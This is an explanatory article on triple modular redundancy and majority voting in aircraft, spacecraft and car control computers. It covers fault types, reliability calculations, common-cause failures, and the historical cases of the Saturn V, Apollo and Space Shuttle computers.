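# Triple modular redundancy and majority voting in aircraft and automotive electronic control units

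## What is majority-vote redundancy, and which faults can it mask?

Majority-vote redundancy lets a control system keep giving correct results after one of its parts develops a fault. Several units perform the same task at the same time, and the system acts on the result that most of them produce. The most common arrangement, triple modular redundancy (TMR), has three units. Designers use it in aircraft and spacecraft, and car makers apply some of the same ideas to the computers that control steering and braking.

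Suppose three computers each use the pilot's controls and the aircraft's motion to calculate how far to move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The correct answer is 2.00 degrees, which each computer stores as the whole number 200, in hundredths of a degree. In the second computer, the bit worth 1,024 flips from 0 to 1, so it sends 1,224, a command for 12.24 degrees. The voter receives 200, 1,224 and 200, discards the value that disagrees, and passes on 200, so the elevator moves two degrees. If the elevator can travel 12.24 degrees in normal flight, a simple check for absurd values would miss this error, but comparing the three values catches it.

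In flight, a single energetic particle, such as a cosmic ray, sometimes changes a piece of stored data. Engineers call this a single event upset (SEU). Airliners typically carry memory that corrects such changes, but that memory does not protect the processor's own registers and cache, as Daniels explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Radiation-hardened chips would help, but airliners don't use them because they are bigger, heavier and slower, and use more power. The main defence is therefore redundancy. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and the other developers also used redundancy within the software. They kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could restore a corrupted copy from the other two.

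### Faults, errors and failures

A channel is one complete redundant path from input to output, and a lane is a subdivision of a channel. The voter is the circuit or program that compares the channels' outputs and selects one. In a car, the computer in a channel is usually an electronic control unit (ECU), an embedded computer that controls a vehicle function such as steering or braking.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the definitions of failure, error and fault used in this field. A failure happens when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. In the elevator case, the bit flip is the fault, the stored 1,224 is the error, and the failure would be a tail surface swinging to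 12 degrees. Often a fault does not lead to a failure, even without a voter. A program may overwrite a wrong value before using it, and a fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. A voter can keep an error from causing a failure, which engineers call masking. How these terms apply also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The second computer failed because it delivered a wrong number, but the control system as a whole did not fail.

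A cracked solder joint is a permanent fault, a flipped bit is a transient one, and a loose connector may cause an intermittent fault that comes and goes. Studies cited in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) found that permanent faults cause only a small fraction of detected errors. Within a single calculation, voting masks permanent and transient faults in the same way. However, a transient fault can leave a lasting error if the computer carries the corrupted value into later calculations. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008) describes one remedy, which is to vote on the contents of memory as well as on the outputs and overwrite any value that differs from the majority. Flight control programs also recover from many upsets without special provision because they calculate mostly from fresh sensor readings and keep little internal state.

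A voting system should remove a channel that has a broken part, but if it also removed a channel every time a stray particle caused an error, it would soon run out of good hardware. Designers can have the system wait to see whether the error persists before it removes the channel. Butler reports that even a delay of a few minutes does not degrade the reliability of a typical voting system.

Majority voting can mask a random fault in one unit, but not a design fault that every unit shares. A random fault is a physical fault that strikes one unit by chance, such as a worn part or a flipped bit. A design fault is a mistake in the specification, hardware design or software. Suppose the programmers got a sign wrong for some rare combination of speed and flap setting. When the aircraft meets that combination, all three computers produce the same wrong value, 1,224, the vote is unanimous, and the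 elevator swings to 12 degrees. A fourth or fifth identical copy would not help, because it would contain the same mistake. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order.

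Physical causes, such as lightning or the loss of a shared power supply, can also affect several channels at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several channels fail from one shared cause, which can also be a design fault. By 2001 Hitt and Mulcare considered such failures the dominant threat to safety-critical systems, ahead of physical hardware faults, which voting handles best. Butler, writing in 2008, knew of no safety-critical system lost to a design error in its hardware, but considered losses from errors in application software "quite numerous".

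### One channel, two channels, three

A single computer can detect only some of its own faults. A watchdog timer restarts a program that has stopped responding, but it cannot detect a program that runs normally and gives the wrong answer. Built-in tests look for broken hardware, and specifications often require them to find about 98% of possible faults. According to Butler, most of these tests also raise some false alarms. The remaining 2% is far too much for a flight control computer, and the computer running the tests may itself be faulty.

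Two computers and a comparator detect faults much better, because almost any random fault in one computer produces a disagreement, even if nobody foresaw that fault. But if the comparator receives 200 and 1,224, it cannot determine which is right. As Johnson notes in *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, the pair can detect a fault but cannot tolerate it. Detection can also fail if both computers receive the same bad input and produce the same bad answer, or if the comparator breaks in a way that stops it from reporting disagreements.

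A third computer allows a majority vote to resolve a disagreement between the other two. It adds hardware, weight and power consumption, and how much it improves safety depends on how reliable each channel is. The vote also protects against only one faulty channel at a time. If a second channel fails while the first is still voting, the voter may receive three different values, or two wrong values that match. If the system has already dropped the first faulty channel, comparing the remaining two can detect a disagreement but not resolve it.

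Five channels can outvote two simultaneous faults, but four cannot reliably do so. In Butler's example, two good processors report that the parachute should open and two faulty ones report that it should not, and the voting logic could easily pick the wrong pair. A four-channel system can survive two faults if they occur one after the other, with enough time between them to remove the first faulty channel and continue with three.

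### Falling silent or carrying on

A unit is fail-silent if it stops its output when it detects a fault, so that it doesn't send a wrong answer. Two processors and a comparator that can cut off their output form a fail-silent unit called a self-checking pair. A system is fail-operational if it continues to perform its function after a fault. Three voting channels are fail-operational for one fault, as are two self-checking pairs if the second takes over when the first stops its output.

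Johnson distinguishes reliability, the probability that a system performs correctly throughout a given period, from safety, the probability that it either performs correctly or stops without harming anyone. Which one a vehicle needs depends on whether its computers can shut down safely. A car can often trade reliability for safety. If a lane-keeping computer shuts down, the driver can still steer, and even a car in serious trouble can usually brake to a halt within seconds. However, stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is hardly safe, and a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels needs its steering computer to keep working at speed. An airliner may be hours from a runway, and if its computers are the only connection between the pilot and the control surfaces, shutting them down would be catastrophic.

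Aircraft designers specify how many faults a function must survive. In civil transports, according to Hitt and Mulcare, automatic landing in bad weather is typically single fail-operational, meaning it still works after any one fault. It is critical only during one phase of the flight. Fly-by-wire control, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces as electrical signals, is critical from take-off to landing and is typically double fail-operational. Plain three-way voting meets the single fail-operational standard but not the double fail-operational one.

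### One in a billion per flight hour

These levels are tied to a numerical limit on probability. Regulators class a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The current US guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the acceptable average probability of such a condition on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. At exactly one in a billion, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would experience the condition about once every 33 years.

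According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

A manufacturer cannot show by testing that a computer meets this target. The expected length of a test is the mean time between failures, multiplied by the number of failures one wants to observe and divided by the number of units on test. Butler and Finelli calculated this for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly figure. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so one unit would need about 1.14 million years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 units running together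 would need 114 years. At the FAA's figure, 10,000 units would still need more than 11 years to produce one failure, and a single failure is very weak evidence for a rate. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that manufacturers can rarely test more than ten.

Fixing bugs as they appear does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli used failure data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate one program's failure rate down to the required level. To reach it, the testers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

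Manufacturers justify the failure rate indirectly. For design faults, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned programme of checks on requirements, design and implementation, because exhaustively testing a complex system is impossible or impractical. For random faults, engineers measure the moderate failure rate of one channel and use it to calculate the much lower rate at which enough channels fail together to defeat the vote.

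### What the calculation takes for granted

That calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli call this the key assumption because it lets designers build a system far more reliable than any of its parts and quantify that reliability. The FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, and its definition of "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent of one another. If one broken connector cuts power to all three computers, that counts as a single failure, and the manufacturer generally cannot justify the design by calculating how rarely connectors break.

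Voting also assumes that correct channels agree. In the elevator example they agreed to the last digit, but real sensors seldom match exactly, and a converter may give slightly different numbers when it reads the same voltage twice. Johnson warns that a voter that requires identical values may find no majority among three healthy channels. Designers have to supply every channel with the same input data or let the voter accept near agreement, for instance by taking the middle value. A Byzantine fault, which makes a unit appear different to different observers, is harder to handle. A faulty unit can make two good computers disagree by sending them different numbers. Butler therefore states that some single faults can defeat a simple TMR system. Protection against one such fault requires at least four isolated units, though the fourth can be a small circuit instead of a full computer.

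In the simplest arrangement, with one voter, the system can be no more reliable than that voter. Designers can triplicate the voters, or let the channels push on the control surface together so that two good ones overpower a bad one. The logic that manages the redundancy can also contain design faults. According to Butler, such logic caused most of the problems that NASA found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter.

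A voter can also protect only the results that reach it. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suffered an upset at 35,000 feet that slightly injured 22 people. Airbus determined that a recent software release for the computer controlling the elevators and ailerons was susceptible to single event upsets, and within a month of the incident it had told operators to go back to the previous version. The US accident investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Daniels's informed guess is that the release had introduced a new function whose results the other channels did not cross-check.

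## How much reliability does voting two out of three add?

On a short mission, majority voting turns a small probability of failure into a much smaller one. Suppose each of three channels has a probability r of working correctly for a whole flight, the channels fail independently, and the voter never fails. The system works if all three channels work, which has a probability of r³. It also works if exactly one channel fails. That can happen in three ways, each with a probability of r²(1 − r). The reliability of the system is therefore

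R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If each channel is 90% reliable, the system is 97.2% reliable, so the chance of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%. If each channel fails once in a thousand flights, the system fails about three times in a million flights. The improvement is greater with more reliable channels because the system fails only if at least two channels fail. If q is the probability that one channel fails, the system fails with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is close to 3q² when q is small.

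Voting lowers reliability when each channel is less than 50% reliable. For example, three channels that are each 40% reliable make a system that is only 35% reliable. The gain from voting, R − r, equals r(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is positive only when r is between 0.5 and 1. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, compares this to democracy, where majority rule works only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

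### Von Neumann's majority organ

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dealt with the harder case in which the voters fail too. His building block was the "majority organ", an element with three input lines whose output follows whichever state at least two of the inputs share. Suppose the organ malfunctions with probability ε, and each input is independently wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with probability

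ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two inputs are wrong, and the other terms account for the organ's own errors. Even when every input is correct, the output is wrong with probability ε.

Von Neumann then considered a long series of stages, with three copies and a vote at each. If ε is below one-sixth, the error rate settles at a stable level, about 10% for organs that malfunction 8% of the time. At one-sixth or above, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss. That limit applies to the most favourable wiring. His construction that worked for any network needed organs that malfunction less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of organs for each extra stage, and he called it impractical.

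Von Neumann credited conversations in 1951 with the physicists Brückner and Gell-Mann. A participant in the early work recalls in a Web of Stories interview that they started with units that were right barely more than half the time, and tried to show that enough of them could make a reliable computer. Von Neumann's calculations, like theirs, treated malfunctions as independent. He chose this assumption for simplicity, but wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another.

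### A shorter mean life, but safer flights

Whether r is above or below 0.5 depends on how long the mission lasts. If a unit has a constant failure rate and a mean time to failure of T, its reliability r after a time t is e^(−t/T). Putting this into the formula gives a reliability of 3e^(−2t/T) − 2e^(−3t/T) for the voting system. The single unit and the voting system are equally reliable when r is 0.5, at t = T × ln 2, or about 0.69T.

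| Mission length, as a multiple of T | Chance that one unit fails | Chance that unrepaired TMR fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 69% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% |

The voting system has a shorter mean life than a single unit. If a single unit lasts T on average, the first failure among three running units comes after T/3 on average. The vote then depends on both remaining units, and one of those fails after another T/2 on average, so the system's mean life is 5T/6.

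Adding two computers shortens the system's mean life because the mean depends heavily on how long the last survivors run. A single unit sometimes lasts two or three times its mean life, but the voting system rarely lasts that long because it stops when the second of its three units fails. These late failures don't matter if T is a thousand times longer than the flight. Malaiya suggests measuring instead how long a system stays above a required reliability. A unit that fails once a year on average stays above 95% for about 19 days, and three of them with a voter do so for about 53 days.

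For long missions, designers can use a system, described in NASA's guidance on spaceborne computers, that responds to the first failure by switching off both the failed unit and one of the two good ones. This helps because a single unit fails half as often as a pair that must both work. The mean life rises to T/3 + T, or 4T/3, where T is the mean life of one unit. However, the system can no longer detect errors by comparing the last unit's output with another's.

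### Voting inside the computer

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) describes a mission that runs past the crossover. Some space and military applications needed a computer to run for about 100 hours with 95% reliability and no maintenance, but that was roughly the mean time to failure of computers then. Without redundancy, every component would have had to last about twenty times longer. Tripling the whole computer would have lowered reliability, as the table shows for a mission of length T.

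Their solution was to divide the computer into m modules, make three copies of each module, and vote after every one. Suppose the adder fails in the first copy of the computer and a register fails in the second. If the only vote is at the final output, two of the three computers are now faulty. With a vote after each module, the system still has two good adders and two good registers, so it keeps working. If the undivided computer has reliability R₀ and the modules are equally reliable, each module has reliability R₀^(1/m), and the whole machine has reliability

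R = (3R₀^(2/m) − 2R₀^(3/m))^m

For a mission as long as the system's mean time to failure without redundancy, the reliability without redundancy, R₀, is 0.368. Dividing the system into 60 triplicated modules raises the reliability to 0.95. With perfect voters, dividing it into more modules always raises the reliability further, and it approaches 1.

Real voters fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated them too. Each copy of a module gets its own voter, and a broken voter spoils only the copy it feeds, so the calculation can treat a voter and its module copy as one unit. If the voting circuitry for each module copy is 99.9% reliable, the machine needs 67 modules instead of 60 to reach a reliability of 0.95. The highest reliability it can reach is 0.988, with about 1,000 modules. Beyond that number, the extra voters cause more failures than dividing the machine more finely prevents.

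At the optimum, a module is about as likely to fail as its voter. Failure rate is roughly proportional to the amount of circuitry, so voters make up half the machine, which is six times the size of the original computer. The 67-module version is only 3.2 times the size. Going from 67 modules to 1,000 cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1.2% but nearly doubles the hardware.

These formulas apply to a machine in which every module is equally reliable and every connection has voters. In a practical computer, one timing circuit may feed dozens of modules, and putting voters at every one of those inputs could do more harm than good. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore used an IBM 704 to simulate a less uniform computer. In each run, the program broke components one at a time, chosen at random according to their failure rates, until the simulated machine failed. From many runs, they found how many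 broken components the machine could survive. They combined this with the number of breakdowns expected in a given number of hours to get a curve of reliability over time.

They compared four designs. The first was a fairly realistic mixture of triplicated modules, some with voters on their outputs and some without. The second replaced each trio that had no voters with a single module, which made the computer less reliable. For the third, they used their formulas to decide which of those trios to replace, and the result was better than either of the first two. The fourth had identical modules and voters everywhere to show what pure TMR could do, but they thought such a design was rarely attainable. The simulation supported their design rules, but it could not test whether real failures are independent, because the program picked each broken component without regard to the others.

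Hardware tests suggest that the usual calculation can be too pessimistic about random faults. For Westinghouse's *Research on Failure Free Systems* (1964), engineers induced randomly chosen sets of component failures in a laboratory model of part of a redundant system. The most common analytical model predicted more than twice as many system failures as they observed. One source of pessimism is that two faults don't always defeat a vote. In an example from the course notes *N-Modular Redundancy*, the correct output is 0110, and two faulty channels produce 1110 and 0111. No two of the three outputs match, but voting on each bit separately still gives 0110.

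As components improved, designers moved towards voting on larger modules. According to NASA's guidance, early studies triplicated individual gates, but voters and extra connections later became too large a share of what could fail. Voting on smaller parts still has an advantage where radiation keeps adding faults. Wu, Rogenmoser and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers*, tested both approaches in simulations of a router, the circuit that passes data between parts of a chip. Three complete routers with a vote at the destination masked every fault that occurred alone, but failed when faults accumulated. When the researchers triplicated all the logic and voted after every storage element, they observed no failures in experiments that averaged more than a million injected faults each. This finely divided router took up 7.04 times the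 area of the original, compared with 3.05 times for three complete routers, but it added only 16.8% to the area of a chip tile that also held processors and memory.

### Failures with a shared cause

All the gains so far depend on the channels failing independently. The simplest way to relax that assumption is the beta-factor model. In *Modeling Common Cause Failures in Systems with Triple Modular Redundancy and Repair*, Cannon, Keller and colleagues trace the model to a 1975 report by Fleming on redundant safety systems. It assumes that a fraction β of a channel's failures come from causes that affect all the channels at once, and that the rest occur independently.

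If a channel fails with probability 0.001 per flight and failures are independent, three such channels with a perfect voter fail about 3 times in a million flights. If β is 1%, meaning that one channel failure in a hundred has a shared cause, shared causes alone defeat the system with probability 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 times in a million flights. Independent failures still add about 3, for a total of about 13. A single voter that failed 10 times in a million flights would add as many system failures as the shared causes do.

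| β | System failures per million flights, three channels | System failures per million flights, five channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.3% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 5% | 52.7 | 50.0 |
| 15% | 152 | 150 |

Shared causes account for most system failures once βq exceeds 3q², or equivalently once β exceeds 3q, which is 0.3% in this example. In the table, going from three channels to five cuts the failure rate about 300-fold if β is zero, but by less than a quarter if β is 1%. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, also conclude that using more copies often brings little practical return, but their reason is the added hardware and more complex voters.

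Because the threshold is 3q, shared causes dominate at a lower β when the channels are more reliable. If channels fail independently, the system can meet a target of one failure in a billion one-hour flights when each channel fails about 18 times in a million flights. Shared causes would then dominate if β were above roughly 0.005%, and with β at 1% the system would miss the target by a factor of more than 180. Shared causes matter much less on very long missions without repair, because independent failures are so common. Cannon and colleagues found that shared failures at up to a tenth of the rate of ordinary ones hardly changed the reliability curve of an unrepaired system.

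The right value for β is hard to establish. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* describes a checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The questions cover matters such as physical separation, differences in design and staff competence. The answers lead to a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices the system operates.

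Field data can be much less favourable. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations to propose β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, two to four times those in an earlier industry handbook. These figures don't carry over directly to flight computers, which work in different conditions and are maintained differently. Even within the study, some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, while others had a great many. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a small β just because it seems reasonable. Zio (2025) warns that risk analysts who leave out dependent failures altogether may grossly underestimate the risk.

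The model is crude. Rausand points out that it allows a shared cause to affect only one channel or all of them, although a fault that disables exactly two of three channels also defeats a majority vote. If engineers remove a shared cause and lower β but leave the total failure rate unchanged, the model also gives a higher rate of independent failures. In reality, removing a cause of failure should lower the total.

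### Hidden faults and repair

Because a voter masks faults, the maintenance crew may not notice that a channel has failed. If one channel is already dead at take-off, the system needs both of the others, so its reliability is r² instead of 3r² − 2r³. With channels that fail once in a thousand flights, the chance of system failure rises from 3 in a million to about 2,000 in a million. That is about twice the risk of flying with a single computer, unless the system can remove the dead channel and handle a later disagreement safely. According to NASA's guidance, this is why the Saturn V rocket's computer had detectors that alerted the ground before launch to any disagreement between voter inputs.

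If nobody inspects or repairs these channels for 100 flights, each one has a 9.5% chance of failing during that time, and the system has a 2.5% chance. If mechanics restore all three before every flight, the system's chance of failing during the 100 flights falls to about 0.03%. Most of the benefit of TMR in regular service therefore depends on finding the first fault before the second one occurs.

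Westinghouse's engineers noted that a working redundant system always contains a correct signal at each stage, so comparing other signals with it can locate a faulty part during normal operation. Lyons and Vanderkulk suggested replacing faulty units while the computer kept running.

The US aviation rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines a "significant latent failure" as a hidden fault that, combined with one or more specific failures or events, would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. It also defines certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory scheduled tasks that the manufacturer and regulator establish during certification. According to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024), amendments that took effect in September 2024 are meant to reduce the risk from latent failures in critical systems such as flight controls.

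Repair can also make the voting system last longer on average than a single unit. If each unit fails once in 1,000 hours on average, repairs take an average of one hour, and failures are independent, the system lasts about 167,500 hours on average before two units are down together. Faster repair would extend this without limit. But if shared failures occur at 1% of the rate of ordinary ones (β = 0.01), the model of Cannon and colleagues gives only about 63,000 hours, and even instant repair cannot raise this above 100,000. In general, the system's mean life cannot exceed 1/β times that of a single unit, because a shared failure leaves no time to repair the first unit before the second one fails.

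That limit applies only to failures that happen together. Rausand gives the example of a room full of gas detectors, where damp air makes all of them more likely to fail, but often at widely separated times. An inspector who finds the first failure and recognises its cause may be able to prevent the others.

Cannon and colleagues cite hardware tests that showed the limit. Experimenters introduced one fault at a time into a triplicated circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring depends on the contents of its memory. If the three copies failed independently, no single fault should have caused a failure, but 2,037 of about 29 million did, and the triplicated circuit was only 51 times less sensitive to faults than the original. In a separate experiment, ordinary TMR made a circuit about 730 times less sensitive, and a technique aimed at shared failures raised the improvement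 to about 11,000 times. The 11,000 figure is rough because it rests on only three failures in 2.4 million faults, compared with 43 in a similar number with ordinary TMR.

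## Why did spacecraft and aircraft designers adopt it?

A spacecraft computer of the 1960s had to last a whole mission without repair, and few computers were reliable enough to do that alone. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *Reliability and Fault Tolerance* lists the typical mean time between failures for a medium-sized computer of around 1970 as 500 hours with commercial parts, 2,000 with military parts and 10,000 with high-reliability parts. At a constant failure rate, the chances of failure during a 250-hour mission are 39%, 12% and 2.5%. The specification for the computer that guided the Saturn V, NASA's Moon rocket, allowed a 1% chance of failure.

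On the ground, staff could run diagnostic programs, replace a broken part or switch to a second computer. In flight there was no technician and no room to store large diagnostic programs, as Avižienis pointed out in *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers* (1969). The computer also had to run at full speed at critical moments, one of which usually came near the end of the mission. Voting suited these conditions because it masks a fault at once, and most missions were short enough for three channels to be more reliable than one. According to the NASA Office of Logic Design's *Redundancy*, the volume, weight and power consumption of the extra hardware kept early space projects from using much redundancy until integrated circuits made it practical.

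Engineers first used redundancy extensively in such a computer on the Orbiting Astronomical Observatory, a satellite project that began in 1960. They replaced each component with two or four copies, wired so that the circuit would survive the loss of one. This hid failures from tests before launch, so faults could accumulate from the day of assembly. As circuits shrank, the copies also sat so close together that one event could damage several. Avižienis thought TMR avoided both problems, because engineers can keep three channels apart and test them by looking for disagreements at the voters.

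### The Saturn V's computer

IBM's launch vehicle digital computer for the Saturn V voted inside the machine, much as Lyons and Vanderkulk had suggested. Its designers divided the logic into seven modules and built three copies of each. The modules averaged about ten voted outputs each, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design, though Avižienis gives 13. The computer's 169 disagreement detectors alerted the ground to hidden faults and let technicians trace a fault to between one and three replaceable subassemblies.

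The memory needed only two copies because a separate check could identify the wrong one. Each stored instruction and each half of a data word had a parity bit, which reveals a change in any one of the other bits. The computer read both memories but used the output of only one. If that output failed its parity check, the computer immediately switched to the other memory and wrote the good data back into both. It then kept using that memory until it produced an error. Data was lost only if the same storage location failed in both memories at once.

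IBM's engineers predicted in NASA's *Saturn V Guidance Computer*, a 1963 progress report, that the voted logic would have a 99.94% chance of surviving a 250-hour mission, compared with 97.18% for a single copy. With the timing circuits included, redundancy cut the predicted chance of failure from about 3.2% to 0.15%, a roughly twentyfold improvement that took about three and a half times as many components. Multiplying by the figures for the memory and the single oscillator shared by all three channels gives the whole computer about a 99.6% chance of survival, compared with 93% without redundancy.

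The engineers took component failure rates from earlier guidance computers, or used their own judgement where a component was too new to have a failure record. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *Description and Performance of the Saturn Launch Vehicle's Navigation, Guidance, and Control* cites results from Saturn V launches as confirmation that the guidance system was adequate. However, a few successful flights are not enough to tell whether a computer is 99.6% or 93% reliable.

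IBM also calculated what would happen if NASA launched with a part already broken. With everything working, the computer and the unit that connected it to the rest of the rocket had a 99.24% chance of lasting 250 hours. A failed part in the voted logic lowered this to 97.6%, and a failed timing circuit lowered it to about 90%. Each timing circuit drove a whole channel, so losing one left no spare copy of any module.

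The rocket used several kinds of redundancy, including voting. *Application of redundancy in the Saturn 5 guidance and control system* (1976) describes a range from duplicated resistors and relays to complete backup subsystems. In *Redundancy employing majority voting for a Saturn servoactuator*, Kalange, Smith and Martin describe an actuator for steering the thrust of the rocket's upper stage, which used voting so that a single failure would not stop the system.

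### Apollo's spacecraft computer did not vote

The astronauts' own spacecraft used a different machine, the Apollo guidance computer, which MIT designed and Raytheon built. The command module and lunar module each carried one. TMR was only proposed for these spacecraft, although some surveys list the Apollo guidance computer as an early example. In July 1963, NASA (1963) compared MIT's single-channel computer with a version of the Saturn machine that NASA's Office of Systems wanted to use instead. That October, IBM's *Apollo Study Report* (1963) examined whether such an adaptation was feasible. The source notes to NASA's *Computers in Spaceflight* record a meeting on the same idea in May 1964.

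In a history of the computer's reliability, Hall (1972) reports that the designers studied various methods of redundancy, but none met the mission's limits on power, size and weight.

The 1963 comparison shows why the choice was close. MIT's computer was expected to run for about 1,500 hours between failures. That was not good enough on its own, so the plan was to carry three spare trays of electronics, enough to replace the whole computer. After a failure, the astronauts would swap trays until the fault cleared, and could then swap further to find the faulty module. With its spares, the MIT computer would have weighed about as much as the Saturn machine, but it used 100 watts instead of 300.

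| Design | Chance of success, 30 hours on and 160 on standby | Chance of success, 190 hours on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT computer, no spares | 95.89% | 88.37% |
| MIT computer, replacing single modules | 99.999% | 99.989% |
| Saturn computer with TMR | 99.91% | 99.41% |

MIT's target was 99.87%, which the Saturn computer would have missed if the crew had left it on throughout. But the calculation ignored repair time and assumed that every spare worked. Finding a faulty module could take up to an hour and a half, while each phase of powered flight lasted only a few minutes. The calculation also left out transient faults, which NASA estimated to be five to ten times as common as permanent ones and which voting, unlike a spare tray, can correct during a lunar landing.

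In the end the astronauts carried no spare trays either. Hall writes that the designers dropped both in-flight repair and a second computer once the spacecraft had other backups to keep the crew safe. The lunar module, for example, had a separate, less capable guidance computer that could abort the landing. The main computer still had to be very reliable, so its designers used few types of components, ran them well below their limits and tested them severely. When built-in circuits detected a fault, the computer restarted its program from a fixed point, which let it recover from many transient faults.

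This worked much better than the early estimates suggested. The computers averaged about 13,000 hours between failures in the field, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design, and Hall recorded no failures in 1,400 hours of flight. For the Apollo 14 mission, Hall calculated a 99.5% chance of success for the command module's computer and 99.85% for the lunar module's. The requirement was 99.8%. These figures count only four of the 16 part failures in flight-ready computers. Hall excluded most of the others because they appeared only in factory vibration tests much harsher than a flight.

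Apollo therefore shows that designers did not always need voting to get a reliable computer. The NASA Office of Logic Design warned that the weight and power used for redundancy might sometimes achieve more in a better single machine. That option is more attractive when the crew can survive losing the computer.

### What fly-by-wire changed

In a conventional aircraft, cables and mechanical linkages connect the pilot's controls to the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces. In the Space Shuttle, computers relayed every command electronically, so the crew had no mechanical controls to fall back on (Tomayko, *Computers in Spaceflight*, 1988).

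Earlier spacecraft could rely on a less capable backup. According to *Achieving reliability*, a history of redundancy in American crewed spacecraft, Gemini's astronauts took manual control if their computer failed, and Apollo switched to a simpler system. The Shuttle had to land on a runway without engine power, and the NASA Office of Logic Design explains that this required too much precision for a less capable backup. The Shuttle's airframe was also unstable, and its control surfaces were powerful enough to break the vehicle if they moved the wrong way.

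The Space Shuttle also had little time to switch computers. The Skylab space station had one active computer and one on standby, and switching between them took up to 2.75 seconds. The Shuttle had to recover in less than one second during launch, re-entry and landing, according to Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*. Designers avoided the delay by having several computers control the vehicle at the same time.

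The Shuttle's designers compared the outputs of whole computers because they had to use off-the-shelf machines and could not build voters into the logic as IBM had done for Saturn. Two aircraft projects had taken this approach first. The Tactical Aircraft Guidance System (TAGS), a research programme, flew a helicopter with three ordinary digital computers and could tolerate the failure of one. NASA's F-8 programme, still under way when Sklaroff wrote in 1975, also used three computers for its fly-by-wire controls.

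Several reasons for voting in spacecraft also applied to these aircraft. Nobody could repair a computer in the air, a flight was short compared with the computer's expected life, and the controls had to keep working without a pause to diagnose a fault. Mechanics could also restore a failed channel after landing, which was not possible for most spacecraft.

### Four computers on the Space Shuttle

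NASA required the Shuttle to remain fully operational after one failure in any subsystem and to remain safe after two. This required four computers, so that after one failed, the other three could still identify a second failure by voting (United Space Alliance, 2007).

The four computers ran identical software. Each requested data from different sensors while the other three listened to the replies, so all four calculated from the same inputs. They also had to stay synchronised, with about 440 cross-checks per second, according to a passage quoted in Chris Johnson's *Space Shuttle General Purpose Computer (GPC) Case Study*. If one computer missed two synchronisation codes in a row, the others voted it out.

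The vote that protected the vehicle took place at the actuators. Each control surface's actuator had four channels, each commanded by a different computer. The channels pushed together, so the good ones overpowered a bad one. Sensors measured the difference in hydraulic pressure at each channel. If the difference at one channel stayed too high for a set time, the actuator bypassed that channel, as long as more than two were operating. With only two left, the actuator bypassed neither, and they could deadlock until the crew reset one.

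Because the actuators masked wrong commands immediately, the computers did not have to detect a failure at once. In each calculation cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others, which compared it bit by bit with their own. If a computer found that another's total differed from its own twice in a row, it voted against that computer. Two or more votes against a computer triggered a circuit inside it that warned the crew. The designers used dedicated circuits for this step because a failed computer might not report its own failure. The comparison took less than 0.2% of the processor's time.

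Sklaroff explains that once only two computers were left, they had to test themselves so that the crew would know which one to switch off after a disagreement. The tests that could run in flight covered about 89% of the processor's critical hardware. A longer program raised this to 97%, but it needed too much time and memory to run in flight, so it ran before the computer joined the group. In Sklaroff's calculation for a typical mission, a group that removed the right computer only half the time at this stage would fail 5.5 times as often as one that always did.

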